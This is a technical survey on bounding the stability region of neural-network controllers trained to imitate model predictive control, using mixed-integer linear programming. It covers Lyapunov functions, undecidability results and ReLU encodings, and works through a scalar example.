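# Outer and Inner Bounds on the Stability Region of a Learned Controller by Mixed-Integer Linear Programming

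## Learned controllers, model predictive control and mixed-integer programs

A controller is a rule that repeatedly turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. It stabilises the system from a given starting state if the system then settles at the intended operating point. Many controllers succeed from some starting states and fail from others, because motors, valves and switches can act only within limits. A controller's stability region is, loosely speaking, the set of starting states from which it succeeds. When the controller is a neural network trained to imitate a slower controller, nobody knows this region in advance, and simulation can only test a sample of starting states. Mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation that combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, can find one set that provably contains the region and another that provably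 lies inside it.

### A system and its policy

The state x of a system is a list of numbers, such as currents and voltages, that changes from one time step to the next. A linear model has the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu,

where x⁺ is the state one step later and u is the input, meaning the command. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B how the input pushes it. Linear inequalities limit both the state and the input. A policy is a function π that maps the measured state to the input, and the words "policy" and "controller" are interchangeable here. Putting the policy into the model gives the closed loop, x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x). Nothing in it remains free: the present state determines the next one, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

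The scalar system x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with |x| ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 1, can be worked through by hand. Without an input, the state grows by half at every step. Suppose the policy is u = −sat(1.2x), where sat clips its argument to [−1, 1]. While |x| is at most 5/6, the input stays within its limits and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.3x, so the state shrinks quickly. When x is above 5/6, the input is −1 and the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.5x − 1. From 1.5, the state goes to 1.25, 0.875, 0.31 and on towards zero. From 2.1, it goes to 2.15, then 2.225, and keeps growing. At exactly 2 it stays put, because the input cancels the growth.

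### Lyapunov functions

A convergence proof must cover infinitely many starting states, so it cannot follow each trajectory. Such proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the scalar loop, V(x) = x² has these properties between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the next state is 0.5 and V drops from 1 to 0.25. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the theorems for systems that move in steps. If a continuous V has these properties around the equilibrium, then trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close and converge to it.

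Even if V decreases at every state in a region, a trajectory that starts there may leave it, so the decrease alone does not show which starting states converge. Suppose the loop x⁺ = −0.9x has been checked only for states between −1 and 10, and V(x) = x² decreases everywhere in that interval. From x = 10 the state jumps to −9. V falls from 100 to 81, but −9 lies outside the interval, where the system may behave differently. The remedy is to find a sublevel set, the set of all states where V is at most some value c, that fits entirely inside the checked interval. Here the largest is |x| ≤ 1. A trajectory that starts there cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c. Control theorists call such a set positively invariant. Since the trajectory stays where the decrease has been checked, it must converge. Bof and colleagues note that a compact invariant set of this kind serves as an estimate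 of the region of attraction, the full set of states from which the loop converges.

### Linear model predictive control

Model predictive control, or MPC, chooses each input by planning ahead. Chemical plants took it up successfully in the 1970s, as Grüne (2013) recounts in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, because their processes were slow enough for the computers of the time. For a linear system the controller measures the state x and solves

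minimise Σ (xᵢᵀQxᵢ + uᵢᵀRuᵢ) + x_NᵀPx_N, with the sum running from i = 0 to N − 1,

over planned inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1}. The plan must start at x₀ = x, obey the model and the constraints, and end with x_N in a prescribed set. The controller then applies u₀, throws the rest of the plan away, measures again and starts over.

The expression inside the sum is the stage cost, which penalises distance from the equilibrium and control effort, and the matrices Q and R set the balance between the two. N is the horizon. The last term is the terminal cost, which accounts for what happens after the plan ends, and the set where the plan must end is the terminal set. The feasible set X_N consists of the states from which at least one plan meets all the requirements, and the controller is undefined outside it.

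A controller can optimise at every step and still fail to stabilise the system, because a short plan with a low cost can lead to a bad state just past its end. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, calls it "somewhat disturbing" that the basic finite-horizon formulation does not guarantee stability. The designer has to ensure it, commonly through the terminal set and terminal cost. Grüne gives the standard condition that every state in the terminal set must have an admissible input that keeps the next state in that set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step.

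The optimal cost V_N(x) then serves as a Lyapunov function, and the reason is worth seeing. After the first planned input, the remaining N − 1 inputs still form a valid plan that ends in the terminal set. Append one more input of the kind the terminal condition promises, and the result is a full N-step plan from the new state. Compared with the old plan it saves the stage cost of the step just taken. The appended step adds a stage cost of its own, but the fall in terminal cost covers it. The best plan from the new state can only be cheaper still, so

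V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − (stage cost of the step just taken).

Grüne concludes that the closed loop is asymptotically stable on the whole of X_N, provided that the model matches the real system.

The scalar policy is also the MPC law with stage cost x² + u², a horizon of one step, terminal cost 4x² and terminal set |x| ≤ 5/6. The controller minimises u² + 4(1.5x + u)². The minimum is at u = −1.2x, which the limit on u turns into −sat(1.2x). The terminal condition holds because the terminal cost drops by 3.64x² in one step, which exceeds the stage cost of 2.44x². The feasible set is |x| ≤ 1.22 at horizon 1, |x| ≤ 1.48 at horizon 2 and |x| ≤ 1.65 at horizon 3, and its bound approaches 2 but never reaches it. At horizon 1 the standard proof therefore covers only |x| ≤ 1.22, although the policy converges whenever |x| < 2, and such gaps between proof and behaviour are common in this field.

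### From explicit MPC to neural networks

The scalar law has three straight pieces: −1 on the right, −1.2x in the middle and 1 on the left. Every linear MPC law of this form is also continuous and piecewise affine. It is piecewise affine because, for a given set of constraints that hold with equality at the optimum, the optimality conditions are linear equations whose solution is an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). Each solution is valid on a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and a different set of constraints holds with equality in the neighbouring region.

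Explicit MPC exploits this by computing all the pieces in advance, so the controller only has to find the region that contains the present state and evaluate one affine formula. This works well for small problems, but m constraints allow up to 2ᵐ combinations, or about a million for twenty constraints. Most never occur, but enough do to make larger problems difficult. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that the number of regions grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of inputs and the number of constraints, even after engineers merge regions or drop redundant ones. In *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) note that the memory needed to store the regions and their formulas can rule the method out for larger systems.

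Solving the optimisation at each step avoids the table but takes time. A power converter may need a new input every few microseconds, and a fast mechanical system every few milliseconds. To avoid both the table and the delay, engineers solve the MPC problem offline at many states and train a ReLU network to reproduce the answers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and replaces negative entries with zero. The network is therefore also a continuous piecewise-affine function, and evaluating it takes a small, fixed number of multiplications. Karg and Lucia show that the number of regions a network can represent grows exponentially with its number of layers, while the memory it needs grows only linearly.

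The stability proof does not carry over to the network because it depends on the applied input being the first step of an optimal plan. If the network's input differs slightly, the system lands in a slightly different state, from which the rest of the plan may break a constraint or miss the terminal set. Even if a plan still exists, the error may raise the cost by more than the stage cost, which is the amount the step should have lowered it by. Near the equilibrium that amount is tiny, so the increase from an error of fixed size can exceed it.

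The scalar example shows the effect at both ends, through two faults that an average training error would not reveal. If the network outputs −1.2x + 0.07 near zero, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.07, which settles at 0.1 instead of at zero. If the network levels off at −0.95 where the MPC law reaches −1, the tipping point moves from 2 to 1.9, and every state between the two, which used to converge, now diverges.

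Recent work on nonlinear MPC starts from the same difficulty. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that a small approximation error does not in general guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability. Projecting the network's output onto a set of admissible inputs ensures constraint satisfaction but not stability. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) modify the MPC problem from which the network learns. They fix the largest tolerable error in advance, tighten the problem's constraints to allow for it, and then alternate training and checking until they can establish, in a probabilistic sense, that the network meets the limit. A third approach leaves the trained network unchanged and determines its behaviour with certainty. Because the network is piecewise affine, this analysis can be formulated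 as a mixed-integer program.

### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle very large ones reliably. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some variables to be either 0 or 1. A binary variable can indicate which piece of a policy applies, or whether a constraint holds with equality. If the objective is quadratic, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, or MIQP. The binary variables make these problems hard in the worst case, since fifty of them allow about 10¹⁵ combinations.

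Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid trying them all. For example, to maximise 5a + 4b + 3c subject to 4a + 3b + 2c ≤ 6, where a, b and c must each be 0 or 1, the solver first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, and its optimum is 8.25, at a = 0.25 and b = c = 1. The original problem doesn't allow a = 0.25, but the relaxation includes every valid solution, so no valid solution can exceed 8.25.

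The solver then branches on a. With a = 1, the best choice is b = 0 and c = 1, worth 8. This valid solution becomes the incumbent, the best found so far. The solver has now proved that the optimum lies between 8 and 8.25. With a = 0, the relaxation reaches only 7. Nothing in that branch can beat the incumbent, so the solver discards it, and 8 is optimal. In a large problem, discarding a branch early can remove millions of combinations, but this is not guaranteed.

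For verification, the bound often matters more than the incumbent. Suppose a program maximises the amount by which a policy violates a requirement. An incumbent with a value above zero gives a state where the policy fails, while a proved upper bound of zero or less means that no such state exists in the set under study. The solver can sometimes prove this long before it finds the exact optimum.

### How the subject developed

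Mixed-integer programs were first used in this area to analyse MPC itself. Holaza, Takács and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws*, replaced the controller's inner optimisation with its optimality conditions and used an MILP to check whether trajectories enter a set of unsafe states. Simon and Löfberg (2016), in *Stability analysis of Model Predictive Controllers using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, applied the same idea to stability. They took the MPC cost as a candidate Lyapunov function and searched for a state from which it rises in one step. The search contains two copies of the controller, one for the present state and one for the next, and binary variables mark which constraints are active in each. If no such state exists, the cost never rises, which proves stability, assuming that the MPC problem remains feasible. A stricter version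 of the test requires a definite decrease in the cost and proves convergence.

On a stable system with two states and a horizon of 10, the MILP took 0.61 seconds, while an older test based on matrix inequalities took 80 seconds. Simon and Löfberg also certified a controller for a simplified fighter aircraft that holds each planned input for two steps, a design that the standard terminal-set argument does not cover. But a loop can be stable even if their test fails to certify it. In one unconstrained example, the eigenvalues show that the loop is stable for every horizon from 8 to 50, the longest they tried, but the test certifies it only from 21. For horizons from 8 to 20, the loop converges but the MPC cost cannot be used to prove it.

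Löfberg proved in 2026 that no algorithm can decide, for every linear MPC problem, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. This holds even with a horizon of one step and identity matrices as weights. The simplest construction takes the plant x⁺ = 2Ax + u and requires the next state to lie in the unit box. Minimising ‖u‖² + ‖x⁺‖² then gives exactly x⁺ = sat(Ax), a type of system whose stability was already known to be undecidable. The same limit applies to ReLU networks, since a small one can reproduce this saturation. Particular controllers may still be easy to certify, and the theorem does not exclude useful bounds.

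Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, applied MILPs to the stability analysis of learned policies. They encode the network with one binary variable per neuron and bound its output over a polyhedral set of states. They then chain k copies of the network and the system model to bound the states the system can reach after k steps. In a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the network is a single affine function, and an eigenvalue check can show that this function is stabilising. If every trajectory from the starting set has entered an invariant set inside that neighbourhood after k steps, they all converge to the equilibrium.

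In the scalar example, trajectories need three steps to enter |x| ≤ 5/6 from |x| ≤ 1.5, but twelve from |x| ≤ 1.99. Each step adds another copy of the network with all its binary variables, so the method becomes computationally demanding near the boundary of the stability region.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compare the learned policy with a baseline policy that is already known to be stabilising, usually the MPC law that the network imitates, so that they can use the baseline's Lyapunov function in the proof. They also give outer and inner bounds on the learned policy's stability region. Their framework accepts any policy that mixed-integer linear constraints can describe, including ReLU networks and MPC laws. They provide an open-source Python toolbox, which they tested on a DC-DC power converter.

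## What the stability region is and why it is bracketed

"Stability region" can mean any of several sets of states. These sets coincide only in easy cases, so a bound on one may not be a bound on another.

### The sets and their definitions

Let the equilibrium be x = 0. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to it. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* and distinguish it from asymptotic stability, which also requires trajectories that start close to the equilibrium to stay close.

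A system can converge from everywhere without being stable in this sense. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, give a map on the interval from 0 to 1 that doubles every state up to 1/2 and sends every larger state to 0. From 0.01, the state climbs to 0.64 before it drops to 0. However small the positive starting state, the trajectory exceeds 1/2 before it reaches 0. The map is discontinuous at 1/2, and they prove that a continuous map of the line cannot behave this way.

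The region of attraction is defined without regard to constraints. The constraint-admissible region is the part of it from which the trajectory never breaks a limit on the state or the input. To see the difference, consider a cart with position p and velocity v, where p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = v + u, |p| ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 1. Under the policy u = −sat(0.2p + 0.9v), a cart that starts at position 9.5 with velocity 1 passes through 10.5, 10.5, 9.5, 7.5 and 5.4 on its way to zero. It converges, but it spends two steps beyond the limit, and if there were a wall at 10, it would hit it. No policy could prevent this, because the first input changes only the velocity, so the next position is 10.5 whatever the input.

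The region of attraction and the constraint-admissible region are both positively invariant, meaning that a closed-loop trajectory never leaves them once inside, since the rest of a converging trajectory also converges. Positive invariance does not imply convergence, though, because a second fixed point, where the system stays forever, is also a positively invariant set.

The feasible set X_N of the baseline MPC, the states from which a valid N-step plan exists, does not depend on the learned policy at all. The completion set Ω, which Schwan, Jones and Kuhn define in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, brings the learned policy π in for a single step:

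Ω = {x : some feasible N-step plan from x has first input u₀ = π(x)}.

The learned policy chooses the first input, and a planner must then complete the task in the remaining N − 1 steps, using any admissible inputs.

A certified region is a set of starting states for which someone has proved convergence. It depends on the method of proof as well as on the system, so one system can have many certified regions.

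### The true region in the scalar example

In the scalar example, x⁺ = 1.5x + u with u = −sat(1.2x), a short calculation gives the region of attraction. Above 5/6 the loop is x⁺ = 1.5x − 1, with a fixed point at 2. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives

x⁺ − 2 = 1.5(x − 2),

so the distance from 2 grows by half at every step. Positive states below 2 therefore move down and end at zero, and states above 2 never return. The same happens around −2 with the signs reversed, so the region of attraction is the open interval (−2, 2).

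Blondel and colleagues give an exact test for such one-dimensional loops. If f is continuous and f(0) = 0, every trajectory converges to zero exactly when f(x) < x and f(f(x)) < x for all positive x, with both inequalities reversed for negative x. The condition on f(f(x)) is needed because a loop can overshoot zero. For example, x⁺ = −1.1x satisfies the first condition but fails the second, because two steps multiply the state by 1.21. The scalar loop passes the test on every interval |x| ≤ c with c below 2 and fails it at c = 2.

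The constraint-admissible region is also (−2, 2), because the policy clips its own output and the state never comes near its limit of 10. No other policy could enlarge this region, because from any state x at or above 2, the strongest admissible input gives a next state of 1.5x − 1, which is at least x.

The feasible set is smaller. With the terminal set |x| ≤ 5/6, the largest feasible state at horizon N is 2 − (7/6)(2/3)ᴺ. For this policy, Ω equals the feasible set at every horizon because the policy applies the maximum input wherever that is necessary.

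The sets differ when the imitation is imperfect. For the earlier network, which levels off at ±0.95 instead of ±1, the table gives the size of x that each set allows.

| Set of states | Horizon 1 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Region of attraction | below 1.900 | below 1.900 |
| Constraint-admissible region | below 1.900 | below 1.900 |
| Feasible set of the MPC | up to 1.222 | up to 1.980 |
| Completion set Ω | up to 1.189 | up to 1.946 |

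Membership of Ω requires only that a full-strength planner could still bring the state to zero after the learned policy's first move. At horizon 10, the state 1.92 therefore lies inside Ω, even though the learned policy takes it through 1.93, 1.945 and 1.9675 to 2.001, from which no admissible input can bring it back. At horizon 1, the state 1.5 lies outside Ω, although the learned policy brings it to zero.

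### Which inclusions hold

The constraint-admissible region always lies inside the region of attraction. So does every certified region, provided that the proof is correct and the model matches the system. Ω always lies inside the feasible set, but it need not contain the region of attraction or lie inside it, as the table shows. Ω also need not be positively invariant, since the trajectory from 1.92 leaves it.

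The regions that Schwan, Jones and Kuhn certify meet further conditions. Their theorem assumes that every state under study has a completion, then uses a sublevel set of the MPC cost that trajectories cannot leave. The certified region therefore lies inside both Ω and the constraint-admissible region. An outer bound on Ω is also an outer bound on any region the theorem can certify, but a state outside that bound may still converge. Schwan and colleagues use "stability region" for the certified neighbourhood in their theory and for Ω in their case study, so the difference is easy to miss.

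Ω leaves out a convergent state only if the learned policy's trajectory from that state breaks a constraint on the way or is outside the terminal set at step N. Otherwise that trajectory is a feasible plan, and the state belongs to Ω. In the scalar example, the omitted states converge too slowly. From 1.5, the loop needs three steps to get below 5/6, and 1.5 enters Ω at horizon 3.

### Two cases that strain the definitions

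Under the policy −1.2x + 0.07, clipped to the usual limits, the loop settles at 0.1 instead of zero. Strictly, the region of attraction of x = 0 is empty, since zero is no longer an equilibrium. No Lyapunov function for zero can exist either, because it would have to rise from zero at x = 0 to a positive value at the next state, 0.07. An engineer who needs an accuracy of 0.1 may be satisfied with this controller, but convergence to a neighbourhood is weaker than convergence to a point. Schwan and colleagues require the learned policy's output at the equilibrium to be exactly the equilibrium input. A designer can enforce this by switching to a linear controller near the equilibrium.

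A decrease condition can also mislead, because trajectories can leave the set where it holds. Consider a loop with x⁺ = −0.9x for x ≥ −1 and x⁺ = 1.9x + 2.8 for x < −1, where the two pieces meet at −1. V(x) = x² decreases at every nonzero state between −1 and 10, but a trajectory starting at 10 goes to −9, then −14.3, and on towards minus infinity. The true region of attraction is about (−3.11, 3.46), so trajectories diverge from about three fifths of the interval between −1 and 10. The sublevel set |x| ≤ 1 is safe, but it covers less than a third of the true region.

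Schwan and colleagues call the MPC cost a Lyapunov function on the whole set under study, then restrict the conclusion to a sublevel set inside it. Detailleur and colleagues use the term only when the set is invariant, meaning that trajectories cannot leave it. Readers comparing papers need to check which definition applies, because under the looser one "a Lyapunov function on X₀" does not mean that every state in X₀ converges.

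### Undecidability

In one dimension, a few inequalities are enough to determine stability. No comparable test exists in general, because the problem is undecidable. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) studied systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Ax), where A is a matrix of rational numbers and sat clips every component to [−1, 1]. They proved that no algorithm can decide for every such A whether all trajectories converge to zero, or whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. The theorem confirmed a conjecture of Eduardo Sontag, and Löfberg's result on linear MPC depends on it.

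The proof makes the system simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape. Two coordinates of the state store the tape to the left and right of the reading head as strings of digits, and each application of a piecewise-affine map performs one step of the program. Another coordinate stays at 1 while the machine runs. When the machine halts, this coordinate falls to zero and brings the rest of the state to zero. All trajectories therefore converge exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, and Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a machine does this. The last step of the proof spreads the map over a larger state vector, so that a single matrix and a single clipping operation reproduce it.

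This rules out an exact general method for the region of attraction. If an algorithm could always compute the region in a form that shows whether it is the whole space, it would also decide global stability. Confining the state to a bounded set does not help, since the state of a saturated system already stays in the unit cube after the first step.

For continuous piecewise-affine systems, Blondel and colleagues show that stability is decidable with one state and undecidable with three, and they leave the case of two open. If the map may be discontinuous, two states are enough for undecidability. For saturated linear systems, the construction needs more states for more complicated machines, and they do not know whether any fixed number is enough for undecidability.

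Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extends the result to linear systems with ReLU controllers. The identity

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

lets a network with one hidden layer reproduce any saturated system. Korda's plant has A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix, so the next state is just the network's output. The theorem therefore concerns the class of all linear plants and ReLU policies together. A given converter or aircraft may be easy to analyse.

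Questions about a single starting state can be undecidable too. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop that starts at a given state ever enters a target set. This holds even with the same trivial plant, three state variables, and a ReLU network with six hidden layers and integer weights. The construction stores two counters in the state that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to a system with bounded states.

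Although stability is undecidable, Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that eventually confirms it for every stable saturated system. The procedure checks that the eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one, then computes the image of the unit cube after one step, two steps and so on, until the image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on nothing saturates and the system is linear. On an unstable system the procedure may run forever, and nobody can calculate in advance how long to wait. For any computable function f, such as 2ⁿ, there are infinitely many dimensions n in which some saturated system sends every state to zero in finitely many steps but needs more than f(n) of them. This also limits the method of Karg and Lucia, which chains copies of the network, because no computable function of the number of states gives a sufficient number of copies for every system.

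Searching for cycles does not settle stability in general, because some unstable saturated systems have no periodic trajectory except the equilibrium itself. The problem is easy for special classes. For example, if A is symmetric, its eigenvalues determine whether the system is stable. Korda also gives tests based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, which prove stability if they succeed but are inconclusive if they fail. Larger tests can succeed where smaller ones fail, but because the problem is undecidable, there is no computable bound on the test size that a stable system might need.

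### Hardness with a single nonlinearity

Even a system with very few pieces can defeat every fast general test. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, study systems

x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx)A₁)x,

where ν is one fixed scalar function, such as a step or a sigmoid. With a step, the system follows one matrix on one side of a plane and another matrix on the other side. They prove that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard. An algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem would therefore yield one for every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

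Their proof starts from a logical formula with n variables and m clauses of three terms each. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They build two matrices of zeros and ones from the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, some product of n + 2 copies of these matrices stretches a vector by a factor of m, and otherwise no such product stretches any vector by more than m − 1. They then scale the matrices so that a stretch of m becomes growth and a stretch of m − 1 becomes decay. Extra state variables store the order in which the matrices apply, and the system is stable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

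Detailleur and colleagues cite this theorem as a hardness result for a loop whose neural network has a single neuron. That is correct for the systems in the theorem, where the neuron's output multiplies the state. In a linear plant, however, the controller's output is added to the state through B. A single ReLU neuron then gives x⁺ = Ax + b·max(0, cᵀx), which also has two linear pieces, but their matrices differ only by the rank-one matrix bcᵀ. The theorem does not cover this narrower family. It also does not show that stability is undecidable for two pieces, a question that Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open.

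### Checking a proposed Lyapunov function

Once someone proposes a Lyapunov function, the remaining problem is to check it. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hyperlyve* that this check is co-NP-complete when the function is a ReLU network. A wrong candidate has a short refutation, a single state at which it fails. To confirm a correct candidate, the verifier has to rule out such a state everywhere, which in the worst case is as hard as any problem in co-NP. The result holds separately for the condition that the function is positive away from the equilibrium and the condition that it decreases.

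Positivity is hard to check because the regions on which the network is affine may have an enormous number of corners. The network's minimum on each region lies at a corner, so the check is quick once all the corners are listed. The decrease condition can be hard to check even on a single region. Yarbrough and colleagues prove this for smooth nonlinear systems in continuous time by reducing a known hard problem about quadratic functions on a polyhedron to that check. The hardness in their proof comes from the plant. If the plant is piecewise affine, one linear program is enough to check each region, and the obstacle is again the number of regions.

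For a linear plant in discrete time with a ReLU policy π, the change V(Ax + Bπ(x)) − V(x) is the output of a ReLU network if V is one. Checking whether any state makes this change nonnegative is a standard network verification problem, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves is NP-hard. The problem is still decidable, because an MILP solver with enough time and exact arithmetic will either find such a state or prove that none exists. However, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a suitable V for every stable loop.

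An outer bound on the region of attraction is also much harder to obtain than an inner one. Once a proof covers a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, simulation in exact arithmetic can confirm any convergent state, since its trajectory enters the neighbourhood after finitely many steps. An inner bound can therefore keep growing in principle. For a state that never converges, the simulation never ends. No general procedure can identify every such state, because combining it with simulation would decide membership in the region, which is undecidable in general. Ω avoids this difficulty because it involves one evaluation of the policy and a plan of fixed length, which an MILP can describe completely.

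## Writing a piecewise-linear policy as mixed-integer constraints

The policy must be written as linear constraints on real and binary variables before an MILP solver can search over starting states. This translation is exact for ReLU networks and linear MPC laws, meaning that the only control input that satisfies the constraints at each state is the one the policy outputs.

### MILP-representable functions

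In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn call a function ψ MILP-representable if some polyhedron P has the following property:

u = ψ(x) exactly when (x, u, z, β) lies in P for some real vector z and some vector β of zeros and ones.

A list of linear constraints defines the polyhedron. The auxiliary variables z usually hold intermediate results, and β usually indicates which piece of the function applies. If the constraints excluded the pair (x, ψ(x)) for some state x, the solver would never examine that state, and if they allowed x to be paired with any other value, the solver could report a failure that the policy never produces.

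A composition of representable functions is also representable. If v = φ(x) and u = ψ(v) are both representable, their combined constraints represent u = ψ(φ(x)), with v as a shared auxiliary variable. The number of binary variables is the sum of those in the two encodings. A verifier can therefore encode a network layer by layer, attach the linear model to obtain the closed loop, and chain several copies of the loop to cover several time steps. The layers can be of different types. In the power converter that Schwan and colleagues study, one layer of the learned policy is a small quadratic program.

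### One ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron computes y = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant. Suppose that a always lies between two known numbers, L < 0 and U > 0. With one binary variable β, four inequalities describe the neuron:

y ≥ a

y ≥ 0

y ≤ a − L(1 − β)

y ≤ Uβ

If β = 1, the upper limits become y ≤ a and y ≤ U. The first, together with y ≥ a, gives y = a, and y ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. If β = 0, the upper limits become y ≤ a − L and y ≤ 0. The second, together with y ≥ 0, gives y = 0, and y ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. The limit y ≤ a − L holds automatically because a is never below L. At a = 0, both values of β are possible and both give y = 0.

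When L is zero or more, y always equals a, so the neuron needs no binary variable. When U is zero or less, y is always 0.

The encoding of a network repeats these inequalities for every neuron, with the outputs of one layer entering the weighted sums of the next. A network of sixty neurons needs at most sixty binary variables, however many affine pieces it has. The paper's formula for a whole network, as printed, swaps L and U, so its single-neuron formula is the better starting point for an implementation.

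*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses a variant in which β = 1 requires a ≥ 0 and β = 0 requires a ≤ −ε, for a tiny positive ε. The binaries then uniquely identify the active piece, which helps when the verifier also needs the slope of the policy. However, the constraints exclude values of a between −ε and 0.

### The scalar policy in full

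The policy u = −sat(1.2x) is a network with two neurons:

u = 1 − ReLU(1.2x + 1) + ReLU(1.2x − 1).

At x = 1, for instance, the neurons give 2.2 and 0.2, and u = −1. Over the interval |x| ≤ 4/3, the term 1.2x ranges from −1.6 to 1.6. The neuron inputs therefore lie in [−0.6, 2.6] and [−2.6, 0.6], and the complete encoding is

y₁ ≥ 1.2x + 1, y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≤ 1.2x + 1 + 0.6(1 − β₁), y₁ ≤ 2.6β₁

y₂ ≥ 1.2x − 1, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≤ 1.2x − 1 + 2.6(1 − β₂), y₂ ≤ 0.6β₂

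u = 1 − y₁ + y₂

Two binaries allow four combinations, but the policy has only three pieces.

| β₁ | β₂ | States | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4/3 ≤ x ≤ −5/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −5/6 ≤ x ≤ 5/6 | −1.2x |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 ≤ x ≤ 4/3 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

The last combination is impossible because it requires both 1.2x + 1 ≤ 0 and 1.2x − 1 ≥ 0. The solver rules it out when it finds that the linear program for that branch has no solution.

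### What the relaxation lets in

Branch and bound begins by letting each β take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating β from the two upper limits on y leaves

y ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L),

which is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, it encloses a triangle. The true neuron occupies only the two lower edges.

At x = 0, the relaxed scalar policy can return any input from −0.3 to 0.3, although the true input is 0. At x = 5/6, it can return any input from −1.11 to −0.51, so the input's magnitude can exceed the actuator's limit of 1. The relaxation is exact at the ends of the interval, x = ±4/3, because each triangle narrows to a point there.

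Whether this slack matters depends on the question. Suppose the verifier asks for the largest next state, 1.5x + u, over |x| ≤ 4/3. The relaxation gives 1, which is the true maximum, and by symmetry the smallest next state is −1. Two linear programs therefore prove that the interval is positively invariant, without branching. Now suppose the constants come from the full state range |x| ≤ 10, so that the neuron inputs have the bounds [−11, 13] and [−13, 11]. With β restricted to 0 or 1, the constraints still describe the policy exactly, but in the relaxation the control input u at x = 0 can range from −5.5 to 5.5. The relaxed bound on the next state over the same interval rises to 6.63. This exceeds 4/3, so it does not prove invariance, and the solver has to branch.

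Engineers call such constants big-M constants, because a careless choice is a very large number M. Constants that are too large slow the solver and can cause numerical problems related to its tolerances. Constants that are too small are worse, because they can exclude states that should be searched. If the limit y₁ ≤ 2.6β₁ were y₁ ≤ 2β₁, no state above 5/6 could satisfy the constraints, and the solver could report that no failure exists without having searched those states.

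### Saturation, piecewise-affine functions and norms

Two nested ReLUs clip a value v to the interval from l to h. First, w = ReLU(v − l) + l raises v to l if v is lower. Then h − ReLU(h − w) lowers w to h if w is higher. With interval bounds on the neurons, even the relaxation of this form stays between l and h, which is an advantage over the side-by-side form of the scalar policy.

A general continuous piecewise-affine function can have one binary variable per piece. Let piece i apply where Fᵢx ≤ gᵢ, with output Aᵢx + cᵢ. The encoding gives each piece its own copy xᵢ of the state:

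Fᵢxᵢ ≤ βᵢgᵢ for every i

Σβᵢ = 1, x = Σxᵢ, u = Σ(Aᵢxᵢ + βᵢcᵢ)

If βᵢ = 0, the condition becomes Fᵢxᵢ ≤ 0. On a bounded piece only xᵢ = 0 satisfies it, so every copy except the active one is zero. The method needs no big-M constant, and its relaxation is as tight as possible because it admits only weighted averages of points on the graph. For the scalar policy at x = 0, it allows inputs between −0.23 and 0.23, compared with ±0.3 for the ReLU encoding. However, the method requires a list of all the pieces, which becomes unmanageable for large MPC laws and networks. It suits functions with few pieces, such as a plant that switches between a few linear models.

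To compare two policies, the verifier needs the size of the difference t between their inputs. For one component with L ≤ t ≤ U, the absolute value z = |t| satisfies

z ≥ t, z ≥ −t, z ≤ t − 2Lβ, z ≤ −t + 2U(1 − β).

This gives z = t when β = 0 and z = −t when β = 1. The constants that Schwan and colleagues print are correct only when L = −U. For a difference that ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, they would exclude every value above 0.1 and understate the largest error by a factor of three.

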